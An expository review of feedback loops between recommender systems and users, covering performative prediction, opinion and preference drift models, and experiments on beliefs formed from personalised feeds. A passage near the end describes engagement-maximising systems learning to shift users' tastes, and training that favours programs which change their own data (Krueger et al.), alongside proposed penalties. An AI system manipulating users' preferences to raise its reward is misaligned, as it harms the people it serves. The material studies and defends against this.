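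Suppose a bank's borrowers each have a 5% chance of default at a low interest rate and a 10% chance at a high one. If the bank predicts 10% and charges the high rate, 10% of them default. If it had predicted 5% and charged the low rate, that prediction would also have come true.

In a self-confirming equilibrium, by contrast, a false belief can persist without becoming true. The user who thinks that source B is useful only 40% of the time doesn't make B any worse by ignoring it. The bank could also have such a belief. If it wrongly thinks that 10% of these borrowers would default even at the low rate, it will never discover the error because it never offers them that rate.

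Dolan's description of Knight's result as a self-fulfilling prophecy is partly right. When the platform predicts a 4 for the good band and overplays it, the listener gets bored and the prediction comes true. But the platform's assumption that the band would score 4 in any mix is still false.

A mistaken prediction can also benefit a listener by making itself true. In the earlier example, the listener would rate a new style 8 after hearing five songs. If the platform wrongly predicted an 8 from the start and kept recommending the style despite five weak responses, its prediction would be correct from the sixth song onwards.

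### Models that are best for the data they create

Perdomo and colleagues call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. They represent a model by its parameters *θ*. The data that result from using it follow a distribution *D*(*θ*), and a loss function *ℓ*(*Z*; *θ*) measures how badly the model predicts a case *Z*. A model *θ*ₛ is performatively stable if it predicts the data created by its own use better than any other model would:

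*θ*ₛ = arg min over *θ* of E[*ℓ*(*Z*; *θ*)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(*θ*ₛ)

"Arg min" means the value of *θ* that makes the expression smallest, and E means the average. A model *θ*ₒ is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each model faces the data that its own use would create:

*θ*ₒ = arg min over *θ* of E[*ℓ*(*Z*; *θ*)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(*θ*)

Perdomo and colleagues show with a biased coin that the two can differ. The same arithmetic applies to a platform that has equal numbers of fans of a topic (*X* = 1) and other users (*X* = −1). The model predicts a click rate of 1/2 + *θX*. The true rate is 1/2 + *μX* + *εθX*, where *μ* is the users' own inclination and *ε* is how strongly the prediction influences them, for example by determining how prominently the platform displays the topic. If the loss is the squared error, then:

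*θ*ₛ = *μ*/(1 − *ε*)

*θ*ₒ = *μ*/(1 − 2*ε*)

The table gives the results when *μ* is 0.1 and *ε* is 0.25.

| | Stable model | Optimal model |
|---|---|---|
| *θ* | 0.133 | 0.2 |
| Predicted click rate among fans | 63.3% | 70% |
| Actual click rate among fans | 63.3% | 65% |
| Average squared error | 0.2322 | 0.2300 |

The optimal model gets the click rate wrong, but its average error is lower than the stable model's. It makes fans more likely to click and other users less likely, and more extreme behaviour is easier to predict. If the company retrained the optimal model on the new data, the next version would predict 65%, the one after that 63.75%, and later versions would settle at 63.3%, which is the stable model's prediction.

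Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, it curves upwards everywhere like a bowl) and if small changes in the model cause only small enough changes in the data. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) calls a model stable if the data resulting from its use can't refute its optimality. This resembles self-confirming equilibrium but differs in two ways. A stable model need only be the best of its type, so it can still predict badly, as in a Berk-Nash equilibrium. The theory also doesn't specify what users believe or want, because *D*(*θ*), the distribution of data that results from using model *θ*, combines all their reactions.

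For the same reason, even a performatively optimal model may be bad for users. The system that showed only source A predicted every click correctly. No model could have a lower loss, so the system was both stable and optimal, but the user still missed a better source.

Comparing successive versions of a stable model won't show how much it has changed people's behaviour. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that Perdomo and colleagues' framework doesn't include the case where nobody uses a model, so it can't define the effect of introducing one. Suppose 60% of fans would click if the company had no model, and 63.3% click with the stable model. Retraining the stable model changes nothing, so comparing the old and new versions would suggest the model has no effect.

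### What accuracy on past data leaves out

Companies often test a new recommender on data logged while an older system was choosing the items. Such a test measures how well the new system predicts users' responses to the items the old system chose.

Two models could describe the listener with the two bands. The first assumes fixed quality and predicts a 4 for each band in any mix. The second accounts for familiarity and predicts the scores in the table. The log comes from a period when the good band had 90% of plays, and at that mix both models predict a 4 for each band, so they are equally accurate. Their predictions differ only for mixes that the platform hasn't tried. For an even split, the first model predicts an average of 4, while the second correctly predicts 7.

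Statisticians can partly correct for the old system's choices if they know how likely it was to show each item. To estimate how a system that plays the dull band five times as often would do, they count each response to that band five times. The method can't work for an item that the old system never showed, such as source B. It also fails for the two bands, though the old system played both, because it assumes that the listener's response to a song doesn't depend on how often she has heard the band before. Reweighting the log to an even split gives 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 4, but the true figure is 7. Users who steer their feeds cause a similar problem.

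A platform can also give users much less value than it could even when all its beliefs are true. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a platform that recommends two items at a time, from which the user picks one or neither. Popular items are worth 1 to everyone on average. Niche items are worth (1 − *p*)/*p* to their fans, who are a small share *p* of users, and −1 to everyone else. If *p* is one in a thousand, a niche item is worth 999 to a fan. The platform knows these figures but not which users are the fans.

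When a platform shows two popular items, a user clicks 84% of the time. Replacing one of them with a niche item raises this to almost 100% for a fan but lowers it to 76% for anyone else. Besbes and colleagues prove that if fans are rare enough, a platform that maximises engagement will never show niche items, so it never learns who the fans are, even though it still predicts the click rate correctly.

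They compare this with a policy that starts by offering each user one popular item and one niche item. It switches to two popular items once the user's choices suggest she is less likely than the average user to be a fan. The table shows how this policy changes engagement and the value users get. The discount factor measures how much weight the platform gives the future, from 0 (none) to nearly 1 (almost as much as the present).

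| Discount factor | Change in engagement | Change in value to users |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

The gain in value is much larger than the loss in engagement because a fan can click only once per round, however much she enjoys the item. These percentages depend heavily on the assumption that each fan gains more from an item when it has fewer fans. In simulations with other distributions of value, showing only popular items also slightly increased engagement and greatly reduced the value users received.

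A model could predict people's clicks perfectly and still not produce the feed they say they want. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) asked young adults to divide coins among news sources. They gave significantly more to high-quality sources but didn't engage with them more than with others. Feeds based on their stated preferences resembled the engagement-maximising feed even less than random feeds did.

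A live experiment can reveal things that logged data can't, because real users respond to the new system's recommendations. *When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity?* (2026) reports a large online experiment that compared a video platform's existing recommender with one designed to arouse curiosity. The new system increased clicks, video views and time spent, and the platform adopted it, although it could backfire with people who preferred familiar content. It passed the test because people responded to it during the experiment, whereas a style of music that takes listeners years to appreciate would fail the same kind of test.

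## Models in which the feed moves opinions and tastes

A stuck belief persists because nothing the user sees contradicts it. A feed can also change a user's opinion or taste by showing them a lot of one thing. People often confuse the two because both can end with a one-sided feed and a user who responds as the recommender predicted.

Researchers can detect drift by measuring opinions before and after exposure, but a stuck belief is the same both times. A user with a false belief about source B needs to read something from B to correct it, while a user whose opinion is drifting needs to see less of whatever is pushing it. Drift also need not involve a mistake, as when someone comes to love true-crime podcasts.

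Models of drift assume that exposure changes people in some way, but they can show how much a recommender strengthens that effect and under what conditions.

### One reader and a news aggregator

Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2018), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, model one user who reads about one issue. Her opinion *o* is a number between −1 (firmly against) and +1 (firmly in favour). Each article has a position *p*, which is either −1 or +1. After each headline, her opinion becomes:

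*o*(*t* + 1) = *αo*(0) + *βo*(*t*) + *γp*(*t*)

The three weights add up to 1. *α* is the pull of her original opinion, *β* is the weight of her current one, and *γ* is the influence of the new headline. The chance that she clicks is:

P(click) = 1/2 + *op*/2

When her opinion is 0.6, for example, she clicks on 80% of articles in favour and 20% of those against. This is a form of confirmation bias, the tendency to prefer information that fits what a person already believes.

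The aggregator records the click rate for each side. It shows the side with the higher rate most of the time and the other side with probability *ε*. If it keeps favouring the same side, her average opinion settles at:

[*αo*(0) ± *γ*(1 − 2*ε*)] / (*α* + *γ*)

The sign is plus if the system favours supporting articles and minus if it favours opposing ones. The table applies the formulas to a user who starts at 0.3, with *α* and *γ* both 0.15.

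| Share of articles from the less-clicked side | Opinion if the feed is mostly in favour | Click rate | Opinion if the feed is mostly against | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.60 | 77% | −0.30 | 63.5% |
| 25% | 0.40 | 60% | −0.10 | 52.5% |
| 50% (random) | 0.15 | 50% | 0.15 | 50% |

A random feed makes a user's opinion milder, because headlines from the two sides cancel out. A personalised feed can double the strength of her opinion or reverse it, and her early clicks influence which of these happens. If she happens to skip the first article in favour and open the first one against, the system may go on prioritising articles against for long enough to change her mind.

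Suppose she ends up at −0.30. The system's records then correctly show that she clicks on 65% of articles against and 35% of those in favour, but not that the opposite feed would have moved her to 0.60 and earned more clicks.

Rossi and colleagues also derive a link between clicks and opinions. If Δ is the distance between her opinion under the personalised feed and her opinion under a random one, with a minus sign if the feed pushes her towards "against", the personalised feed raises the click rate by:

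(*α*/2*γ*) *o*(0) Δ + ((*α* + *γ*)/2*γ*) Δ²

In the first row of the table, Δ is 0.45 for the feed in favour and the gain is 27 percentage points. *ε* doesn't appear in the formula, so a platform that adds randomness to reduce its effect on her opinion also gets fewer clicks.

The result depends on two assumptions about the user, that headlines influence her opinion and that she has confirmation bias. If headlines had no influence (*γ* = 0), her opinion would stay at 0.3 even as the feed became one-sided. Without confirmation bias, her clicks would not depend on her opinion, so the system could favour one side only temporarily, by chance.

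She also gives the hundredth headline as much weight as the first. She ignores how the system chose the headlines, which is an extreme form of the selection neglect measured in the urn experiment. Every headline influences her, whether or not she clicks. Rossi and colleagues consider this assumption conservative, since the feed would bias her more if only the articles she read could influence her. But the assumption also makes exploration more effective than in the example of sources A and B, where the user learned nothing from the items she skipped.

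### Interests that grow without limit

In that model, the user's original opinion keeps pulling her back. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, remove this pull and ask whether a person's interests can move arbitrarily far from where they began. They write *μ*ₜ(*a*) for the user's interest in item *a* at time *t*, which is positive if she likes the item and negative if she doesn't. The total change in her interests is:

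‖*μ*ₜ − *μ*₀‖ = √ Σₐ (*μ*ₜ(*a*) − *μ*₀(*a*))²

They call her interests weakly degenerate if this distance is certain to pass any given limit eventually, and strongly degenerate if it is certain to grow towards infinity. The weak condition is easy to meet, because even an interest that moves up or down at random, with no trend, will pass any limit given unlimited time.

To separate the user's part in the loop from the system's, they first suppose that the feed shows one item for ever, which leaves the system no choices to make. In the simplest version, her interest changes by this rule:

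*μ*ₜ₊₁ = (1 + *k*)*μ*ₜ + *b*

Suppose *b* is 0 and her interest starts at 1. If *k* is 0.1, her interest reaches 2.6 after ten showings and 117 after fifty. A recommender that keeps showing the item can only affect how quickly her interest degenerates. If *k* is −0.1, her interest falls to 0.35 after ten showings and then approaches zero, and no recommender could make it degenerate.

Jiang and colleagues then simulated systems that chose five items at a time from a pool of 100. A user whose interest in an item was *μ* clicked on it with probability 1/(1 + e^−*μ*), and her interest rose by *δ* after a click and fell by *δ* after a skip. On average, this makes both mild likes and dislikes stronger. For example, if *δ* is 0.01 and her interest is 1, she clicks 73% of the time, so her interest rises by an average of about 0.005 per showing. If her interest is −1, it falls by the same amount on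 average.

The paper states that interest in every simulated item goes to plus or minus infinity, but the rule implies this only for items with a positive *δ*. The simulation drew *δ* at random between −0.01 and 0.01, so for about half the items a click lowered interest and a skip raised it. Interest in those items keeps returning towards zero, as when a listener tires of a song and likes it again after a break. Runaway interest therefore depends on assuming that people like something more after clicking on it.

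Of the systems tested, the one that chose items at random changed users' interests most slowly. Two standard methods that balance exploration with exploitation were faster, and a system that knew the user's current interests exactly was faster still. The fastest system always showed the items with the highest *δ*, a strategy that also maximised clicks in the long run.

Adding a little noise to the system that knew the user's interests sped up the change, because the system then sometimes showed items whose appeal grew faster than her initial favourites' did. Larger amounts slowed the change. A more reliable remedy was to keep adding new items in proportion to the time elapsed, so that a system could limit how often it showed any one of them. Even then, the two systems with perfect knowledge of her interests or of *δ* kept pushing her interests further, because they had no such limit.

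### Preference amplification

Jiang's items are independent of one another, so the system learns nothing about the rest from a click on one. Real recommenders rely on similarities between items. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) studies drift in matrix factorisation, a common type of recommender that describes each item by a list of numbers *x* and each user by a list *u*. The system multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the results to get a score *s*. A standard curve, *σ*, then turns *s* into a predicted probability that the user will like the item. The system shows high-scoring items more often and adjusts *u* after the user responds.

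The paper assumes that the user's true probability is always a little more extreme than the prediction:

P(like) = *σ*(*s*) + *g* · *m*(*s*) · *r*(*s*)

The parameter *g* is how easily exposure influences her, and *m*(*s*) is the smaller of *σ*(*s*) and 1 − *σ*(*s*), which keeps the result between 0 and 1. The drift function *r*(*s*) = 2.33*s*e^(−*s*²) is positive for items with positive scores and negative for items with negative scores. Its magnitude is largest at moderate scores, on the assumption that people with firm opinions are harder to influence.

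| Score | Predicted chance of a like | True chance if *g* is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 38% | 21% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 79% |
| 2 | 88% | 89% |

When the system records 79% instead of 62%, it raises the score. Her true preference is then slightly more extreme than the new prediction, so the system raises the score again. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that if the items are varied enough, the only resting point is a user with no preferences, for whom every number in *u* is zero. From any other starting point, the overall size of *u* increases on average at every step, though the proof doesn't establish how quickly.

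If *g* is zero, the expected adjustment is zero and *u* stays the same on average, so the amplification comes entirely from the assumed drift. The model also defines the user's preferences relative to the system's prediction. It therefore can't represent a user whose tastes differ from the prediction for reasons of her own, or show whether ordinary corrections from such users would outweigh the drift.

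In simulations, the system showed borderline content more and more often to users with some initial interest in it, even when such content made up only 0.1% of the catalogue. This happened because likes for ordinary items that resembled borderline content raised the borderline content's score.

The paper also reports a three-week experiment on Facebook's video recommendations, with 37,000 people in each of two groups. More than a quarter of the videos in their feeds, on average over a week, contained borderline nudity. For one group, Facebook multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1. That group saw fewer of them, and its likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%, which suggests that the feed had been showing these people more of the material than they wanted. But the experiment didn't measure whether their tastes had changed, so it doesn't confirm the drift in the model.

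### When behaviour changes and taste doesn't

People can start to behave alike even if their tastes never change. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2018) simulates 100 users, each of whom assigns a fixed value to every item. Users know most of that value in advance. When choosing, they multiply the part they know by *n*^(−0.8), where *n* is the item's position in the ranking, so the tenth item must seem 6.3 times as good as the first to compete with it.

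Chaney and colleagues measured similarity with the Jaccard index, the number of items two users have both chosen divided by the number either has chosen. If two people have each read ten articles, five of them the same, the index is 5/15, or 0.33. Because people with similar tastes should make some of the same choices anyway, they used as a baseline an ideal system that knew every user's true values.

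When the simulated systems trained only once, users became slightly more alike than under the ideal system, and the difference then faded. When the systems retrained after every round, the difference kept growing, but users got no corresponding gain in value. Each system treated choices that its own rankings had influenced as evidence of taste. Users who got less value also tended to be the ones whose choices had moved closest to those of similar users.

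The results depend on rank influencing what users choose. If users ignored the order of the list, the recommendations would not change their choices, and retraining would have no effect to amplify.

### Diversity within and between people

Researchers can measure diversity as the range of what each user reads or as the difference between users, and a recommender can increase one while reducing the other. Suppose Carla reads only about gardening and David only about chess. A recommender that promotes whatever is popular might get both of them to read about both topics, so each reads more widely but their reading becomes the same. If they both start with both topics and a personalised feed steers Carla to gardening and David to chess, each reads more narrowly and the difference between them grows.

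| | Topics each person reads | Topics they have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Carla reads gardening, David reads chess | 1 | 0 |
| Both read both | 2 | 2 |

Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar found the first pattern in a simulation with items arranged in a ring. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, whose retraining model was described earlier, simulated shopping and music listening. In its simulations, people who followed recommendations more often could consume a wider range of items than people who followed them less. But when people kept following recommendations at the same rate, each person's range shrank as the loop continued.

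Both findings can be true at once. In an invented example, people who rarely follow recommendations might go from listening to ten artists a month to six, while people who often follow them go from fourteen to nine. Comparing the two groups on either date would suggest that recommendations broaden taste, even though both groups are narrowing. Total demand often became more concentrated on popular items, depending on the type of recommender and the market.

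### Ranking by likes and shares

On a social network, one person's clicks and shares can change what everyone else sees. Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio model this in *Ranking for engagement* with news items that each give an estimate of some fact, such as the net benefit of a vaccine. These estimates cluster around the truth. Users have their own estimates, and most users tend to click on items from their own side. After clicking, a user may "highlight" the item by liking or sharing it, but only if its estimate is close to hers.

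The platform ranks items by popularity. A click adds 1 to an item's popularity, and a highlight adds a further *w*. Since people click more on items near the top, popular items become more popular. In the long run, the clicks on items with estimate *y* are roughly proportional to:

(1 + *w* · *h*(*y*)) · *f*(*y*)

*f*(*y*) is how common such items are, and *h*(*y*) is how often readers highlight them. When *w* is zero, clicks follow the supply of news and are most common near the truth. When *w* is large, clicks follow the highlights.

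The crucial assumption is that people with extreme views highlight more. In one version of the formula, the chance that a user is someone who highlights at all is zero at the centre, 39% at one standard deviation from the centre and 86% at two. The table gives simulated results with and without this assumption. Misinformation is the average distance of the clicked items from the truth, and polarisation measures the distance between what the two sides click on.

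| | Polarisation | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights have no weight | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| *w* = 100, extreme users highlight more | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| *w* = 100, extreme users do not highlight more | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Without the assumption that people with strong views highlight more, giving weight to highlights brings clicks closer to the truth, because most users are near the centre and central items collect the most highlights. Engagement increases with *w* in both cases, so a platform that looked only at engagement would choose a high weight without learning whether the news it spread was accurate. Germano and colleagues cite evidence that people with strong views do share more political news, but that sharing of sport and entertainment doesn't follow this pattern. The same ranking rule could therefore do harm when applied to political news but not when applied to sport or entertainment.

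Personalisation, which here means giving more weight to the behaviour of users on the reader's own side, further increases polarisation and engagement but has almost no effect on misinformation. The model doesn't specify how people revise their beliefs. Its results concern what people click on, and they imply a drift in opinions only if readers' views move towards what they read.

*Feed for good?* (Risco and Lleonart-Anguix, 2024) presents a theoretical model in which learning vanishes as an engagement-maximising platform grows, even though more people have something to share. The platform relies too heavily on similarities between users, which locks them into echo chambers. One possible reason is that a larger platform can find closer matches for each user, and someone who has nearly the same information as she does can teach her very little. Her beliefs may hardly move even though she sees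 plenty of posts, which is closer to a stuck belief than to drift. In the model, a chronological feed, like those that platforms brought back after the European Union's Digital Services Act, was not enough to solve the problem.

### Polarisation without an engagement algorithm

A network may divide even without a recommender. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built a simple network of 500 users, all played by a language model and given political views and backgrounds based on American survey data. The users could post, repost and follow one another. No algorithm predicted what they would engage with, although widely reposted items were more likely to reach strangers.

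The characters still ended up following mostly people from their own party. A few accounts got most of the attention, and more partisan accounts tended to do better. Larooij and Törnberg then tried six changes to the platform, and none solved all three problems. A chronological feed spread attention more evenly but gave extreme voices a greater advantage.

This counts against the idea that removing the ranking algorithm would be enough to prevent division. But the characters had fixed political profiles, so the network sorted them by opinion without changing what they thought. The language model was also trained on human writing, including posts from platforms that rank by engagement, so the characters may have reproduced habits people picked up there.

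### Whether a system gains by changing its users

In most of these models, influence on users is a side effect. Rossi's aggregator favours the side with the higher click rate so far. A system that maximises engagement over a longer period could do better by showing content that makes users easier to please later.

Suppose a user always clicks on 50% of general news. At first she clicks on only 30% of videos about a celebrity feud, but each one she is shown makes her more interested and raises her click rate by 10 percentage points, up to 90%. A system that looks one step ahead always shows general news and gets an average of 5 clicks from ten items. A system that looks ten steps ahead shows the feud, because that gets an average of 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.8 + 4 × 0.9 = 6.9 clicks. The second system can learn to do this from data in which showing the feud early leads to more clicks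 later, even if it has no concept of changing a person's taste.

A short-sighted objective may not remove this incentive. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested learning programs on a simple task in which the action with the higher immediate reward made the next round worse. A program that maximised only immediate reward should always have chosen that action. But when an outer training process repeatedly copied the programs with the best results, it could favour programs that chose the lower immediate reward and so improved later rounds. Something similar could happen if a company tests several short-sighted recommenders for months and keeps the one with the most engagement, which may have done well by changing its users. Krueger and colleagues propose moving the programs between groups of users during training, so that no program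 benefits from the changes it causes.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll and colleagues (2022) try to estimate how a new recommender would change users' preferences, using a model trained on records of past behaviour. A designer can then set a standard for safe changes, such as how preferences would have developed without the system's interference, and penalise the recommender when the predicted changes depart from it. In simulations, recommenders trained with this penalty avoided manipulative behaviour and still generated engagement.

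The hard part is deciding which changes to penalise. In the earlier example based on Knight's work, a listener disliked a new musical style at first and then came to enjoy it. A system that looked far enough ahead would play her the style, and she would be glad it did. The user who came to enjoy the celebrity feud might also be glad, or she might feel her time was wasted. Her clicks would be the same either way, so the designer has to decide in some other way whether the change was good for her.

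## Experiments on what people come to believe from filtered information

Researchers can't tell from clicks whether a feed has left someone well or badly informed, so they have to ask people what they believe. In most of these experiments, the researchers decide what participants see and measure how their beliefs change, which tests one link in the feedback loop. To test the whole loop, an experiment must also let each participant's responses change what they see next.

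### A personalised feed of invented aliens

In *Algorithmic personalization of information can cause inaccurate generalization and overconfidence*, Bahg, Sloutsky and Turner (2025) created a feedback loop in a laboratory task. Participants learned to sort crystal-like "aliens" into eight categories. Because the researchers had invented the aliens, participants had no prior opinions about them. Grey boxes hid each alien's six features, such as brightness and curvature, until the participant clicked on them. Dolan (2025), in *Personalization algorithms create an illusion of competence, study finds*, reports that the researchers recruited 343 people online and analysed the results of 200.

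A control group saw all eight categories equally often and opened every box. Another group chose which categories to study. For the remaining three groups, an algorithm modelled on YouTube's recommender picked the aliens. It treated opened boxes as engagement, and predicted what share of an alien's boxes the participant would open:

*μ* = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*ᵀ*Bu*))

Here *u* lists how often the participant has opened each of the six features, *x* lists the alien's features, and *B* is a grid of weights that the researchers fitted to data from the people who chose for themselves. A higher score *x*ᵀ*Bu* means more expected clicks. After each alien, the system updated *u*, ranked 32 aliens by *μ* and drew the next one from the top 12. The weights in *B* stayed fixed, so the system adapted to each participant without retraining on the group's data.

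This narrowed what people saw. The main analysis covers two sets of categories. Of the 120 people with personalised feeds, 109 saw no aliens from at least one category during the 128 trials.

Participants then sorted new aliens and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. According to The Debrief's *Personalization Algorithms Are Quietly Changing How Your Brain Learns, New Study Warns*, people with personalised feeds usually put aliens from categories they had never seen into familiar ones, even though they could choose the unseen categories' names. When they were wrong, they tended to be more confident about aliens from categories they had hardly seen than about those from categories they knew better. An earlier conference abstract, *The effects of personalization on category learning* by Bahg, Day and colleagues, suggests that this may happen because people assume that what they haven't looked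 at resembles what they have, which would make an unfamiliar alien seem familiar.

The evidence on accuracy is less consistent. Bahg and colleagues used Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are if personalisation does harm than if it makes no difference. When they compared the whole pattern of errors with the control group's, the factors ranged from about 4 to 30. When they counted correct answers, the factors ranged from 1.4 to 10, and half were below 3, which is weak evidence. In another test, participants judged whether two aliens belonged to the same category, and no personalised group did clearly worse than the control group. With a third set of categories, the control group made as many errors as the other groups, apparently because the categories were too hard to tell apart.

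Four of the five premises of the argument about stuck beliefs held in this experiment. Participants' clicks shaped what they saw, they had no other source of information, they seem to have drawn no conclusion from the gaps, and the system explored too little to fill them. But the system left aliens out because it predicted fewer clicks on their features, not because it predicted that they would clash with anyone's beliefs.

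The experiment also tested only part of what makes a belief a self-confirming equilibrium. A participant's errors about unseen categories were consistent with her data, because she had no data on them. But her beliefs about those categories did not cause her to avoid them, and the researchers measured her beliefs only once. The experiment therefore shows that a personalised feed can produce confident errors about what it leaves out, but not that those errors keep the feed narrow. It also had no group that saw an equally narrow selection chosen in some other way, so the harm may come from the narrowness and not from the personalisation.

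### Avoiding things that seem bad

Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The Limits of Learning*, studied a learning trap like the one that catches a seller who stops trying a price. People decided whether to approach or avoid a series of creatures, and found out whether a creature was dangerous only if they approached it. The danger depended on a combination of two features, but many people settled on a simpler rule that used only one. They avoided the dangerous creatures but also some harmless ones, and since they no longer approached those, they never discovered the mistake. Rich and Gureckis tried several changes to the task that they expected to help, but people still fell into the trap.

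This is a self-confirming equilibrium with one player. No recommender took part, so the participants did all the filtering themselves.

Later work suggests that the evidence people gather matters more than how they reason about it. In *Children Are More Exploratory and Learn More Than Adults in an Approach-Avoid Task* (2022), Liquin and Gopnik found that young children took more chances than adults in a task of this kind and were better at learning the true rule, although they too expected losses from exploring. Adults given the kind of evidence that children typically collected learned as well as children did, and children given the adults' evidence did as badly as adults. This implies that adults with a stuck belief can learn from the missing evidence once they have it. But the participants had no loyalty to their mistaken rule, whereas people may be loyal to a political view.

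### Five ways of ranking the same posts

In *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2024) compared several ranking rules using real arguments. They registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 1,500 Americans in two waves. The 2026 version, published at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, reports the same main findings.

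In the first wave, 497 people voted on 72 short posts about six topics. Three topics were forecasts that nobody could check at the time, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record. The other three were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity. Participants could vote each post up or down, or pass.

Participants' votes are relevant to the premise that contrary items get less engagement. People upvoted 57% of the posts they agreed with and 24% of those they disagreed with, but they downvoted 21% and 49% respectively. Counting both kinds of vote as engagement, people responded to about 78% of the posts they agreed with and 73% of the others. A system that counted only upvotes would therefore hide contrary posts, while one that counted every vote would treat the two kinds of post about the same. The experiment required at least two upvotes and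 two downvotes per topic, so people may have downvoted more than they normally would.

In the second wave, 995 new people gave their beliefs on a scale from 0 to 100, read a feed of three posts on each topic, and answered again. Burton and colleagues assigned each person to one of five rules for choosing the posts:

- Random: any three posts on the topic.
- Engagement: the posts with the most votes of either kind.
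- Personalised engagement: the posts with the most upvotes from the reader's own political side.
- Bridging: the posts with the most even balance of liberal and conservative upvotes.
- Intelligence-based: the posts that the other side upvoted and the reader's own side passed over.

Bridging is meant to produce consensus, which the researchers measured by how much the spread of opinions shrank. The intelligence-based rule is meant to improve accuracy, which they measured by squared error, both for individuals and for the average belief of a group. If someone's belief that an event will happen falls from 30 to 20 and the event does not happen, her squared error falls from 900 to 400.

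They then drew 10,000 groups of 100 people from each condition and compared them. The table shows how often a group under the named rule did better than a group under each alternative. A figure of 50% would mean no difference.

| Alternative | Bridging: consensus | Intelligence-based: group accuracy | Intelligence-based: individual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 35% | 67% | 80% |
| Engagement | 38% | 17% | 25% |
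| Personalised engagement | 65% | 60% | 72% |
| Bridging | – | 57% | 59% |
| Intelligence-based | 33% | – | – |

Personalised engagement did worst on all three measures, but its readers gave their posts the most upvotes and rated them the most insightful. This is the clearest experimental evidence that a feed can please people while misinforming them, and that measuring only approval would not reveal the problem.

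The results are less favourable to the alternatives. Bridging produced more consensus than personalised engagement ranking but less than random selection. The intelligence-based rule did much worse than plain engagement ranking, whose readers rated their posts the least civil and most emotional. University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*, a summary of the study, states that the intelligence-based rule beat engagement ranking on accuracy. In the 2024 figures, it beat only personalised engagement ranking. Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) says more carefully that no approach was best on every topic.

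The percentages also make the effects look bigger than they are for any one reader. Averages of 100 people vary much less than individuals do, so a small shift can decide most comparisons between groups. About 200 people saw each kind of feed, so by a rough calculation the 72% in the table corresponds to a difference of about 0.06 standard deviations at the individual level, which could easily arise by chance. Burton and colleagues did not run significance tests on these outcomes because they could have made any result significant by drawing more groups.

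With only three forecasts, luck also matters. July 2023 was the hottest on record, so a feed that happened to push people towards "yes" would have looked accurate even if its arguments were poor.

The votes from the first wave determined the feeds in the second, but no participant's votes changed their own feed. The experiment therefore tested only how feeds affect beliefs, over a few minutes and with three posts per topic. It can't show whether the errors would last.

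### Random peers

A small experiment did let people's choices shape what they saw next. In *Exploring the Role of Randomization on Belief Rigidity in Online Social Networks*, Proma, Baten and colleagues (2024) recruited 163 people for an hour-long session of five rounds. In each round, participants rated a statement about spending money on climate change from 1 to 7 and explained their answer. They then read three other people's answers, could revise their own, and chose three people to follow.

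For 82 of the participants, the system recommended people with similar views, and in the next round they read the answers of the three people they had chosen. For the other 81, it recommended people at random, and in the next round they read the answers of only one of their three choices, plus two people the system picked at random from those they hadn't chosen.

If reading the views of similar people makes beliefs rigid, the second group should have changed their minds more often. They revised their ratings 27.4% of the time and the first group 22.9%, but the difference was not statistically significant. In both groups, people who changed their ratings tended to move towards the views they had just read, and did so about equally strongly.

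The random group followed people whose views were further from their own, an average of 1.5 points away compared with 1.2, but the system had offered them a more varied choice. They still preferred people with closer views, since those they decided not to follow were 2.1 points away on average.

The ROC HCI laboratory at the University of Rochester, which ran the study, says in *Can Randomness Fix Social Media?* that randomisation weakens the feedback loop and makes users more open to differing views. The data support a more modest conclusion, that people accepted somewhat more varied company when the system offered it. The study didn't show that this made them more likely to change their minds. Five rounds may be too few for the two groups to diverge. The statements were also about how much to spend, so a participant who refused to change her rating wasn't necessarily wrong.

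### Beliefs about films that users had not watched

In experiments outside the laboratory, researchers rarely ask people about things they have never tried. The MovieLens experiment described earlier is an exception. It measured how recommendations changed users' expectations of films they hadn't seen, and whether they then watched those films.

The experiment therefore tested two links, from recommendation to belief and from belief to behaviour. It did not test whether behaviour then changed the recommendations, because the researchers decided which films the site could recommend. The result also differs from what Bahg and colleagues found. Their participants got no information about the aliens missing from a personalised feed, whereas a MovieLens recommendation came with a prediction about a film the user had not yet tried.

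### Systems that learn from people's answers

The systems discussed so far choose what people see. Some AI systems instead give their own answers, which they have learned from other people's answers, so they can pick up people's mistakes and repeat them to users.

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. In the first, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average face was more sad or more happy. Half the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their judgements chose "more sad" 65% of the time.

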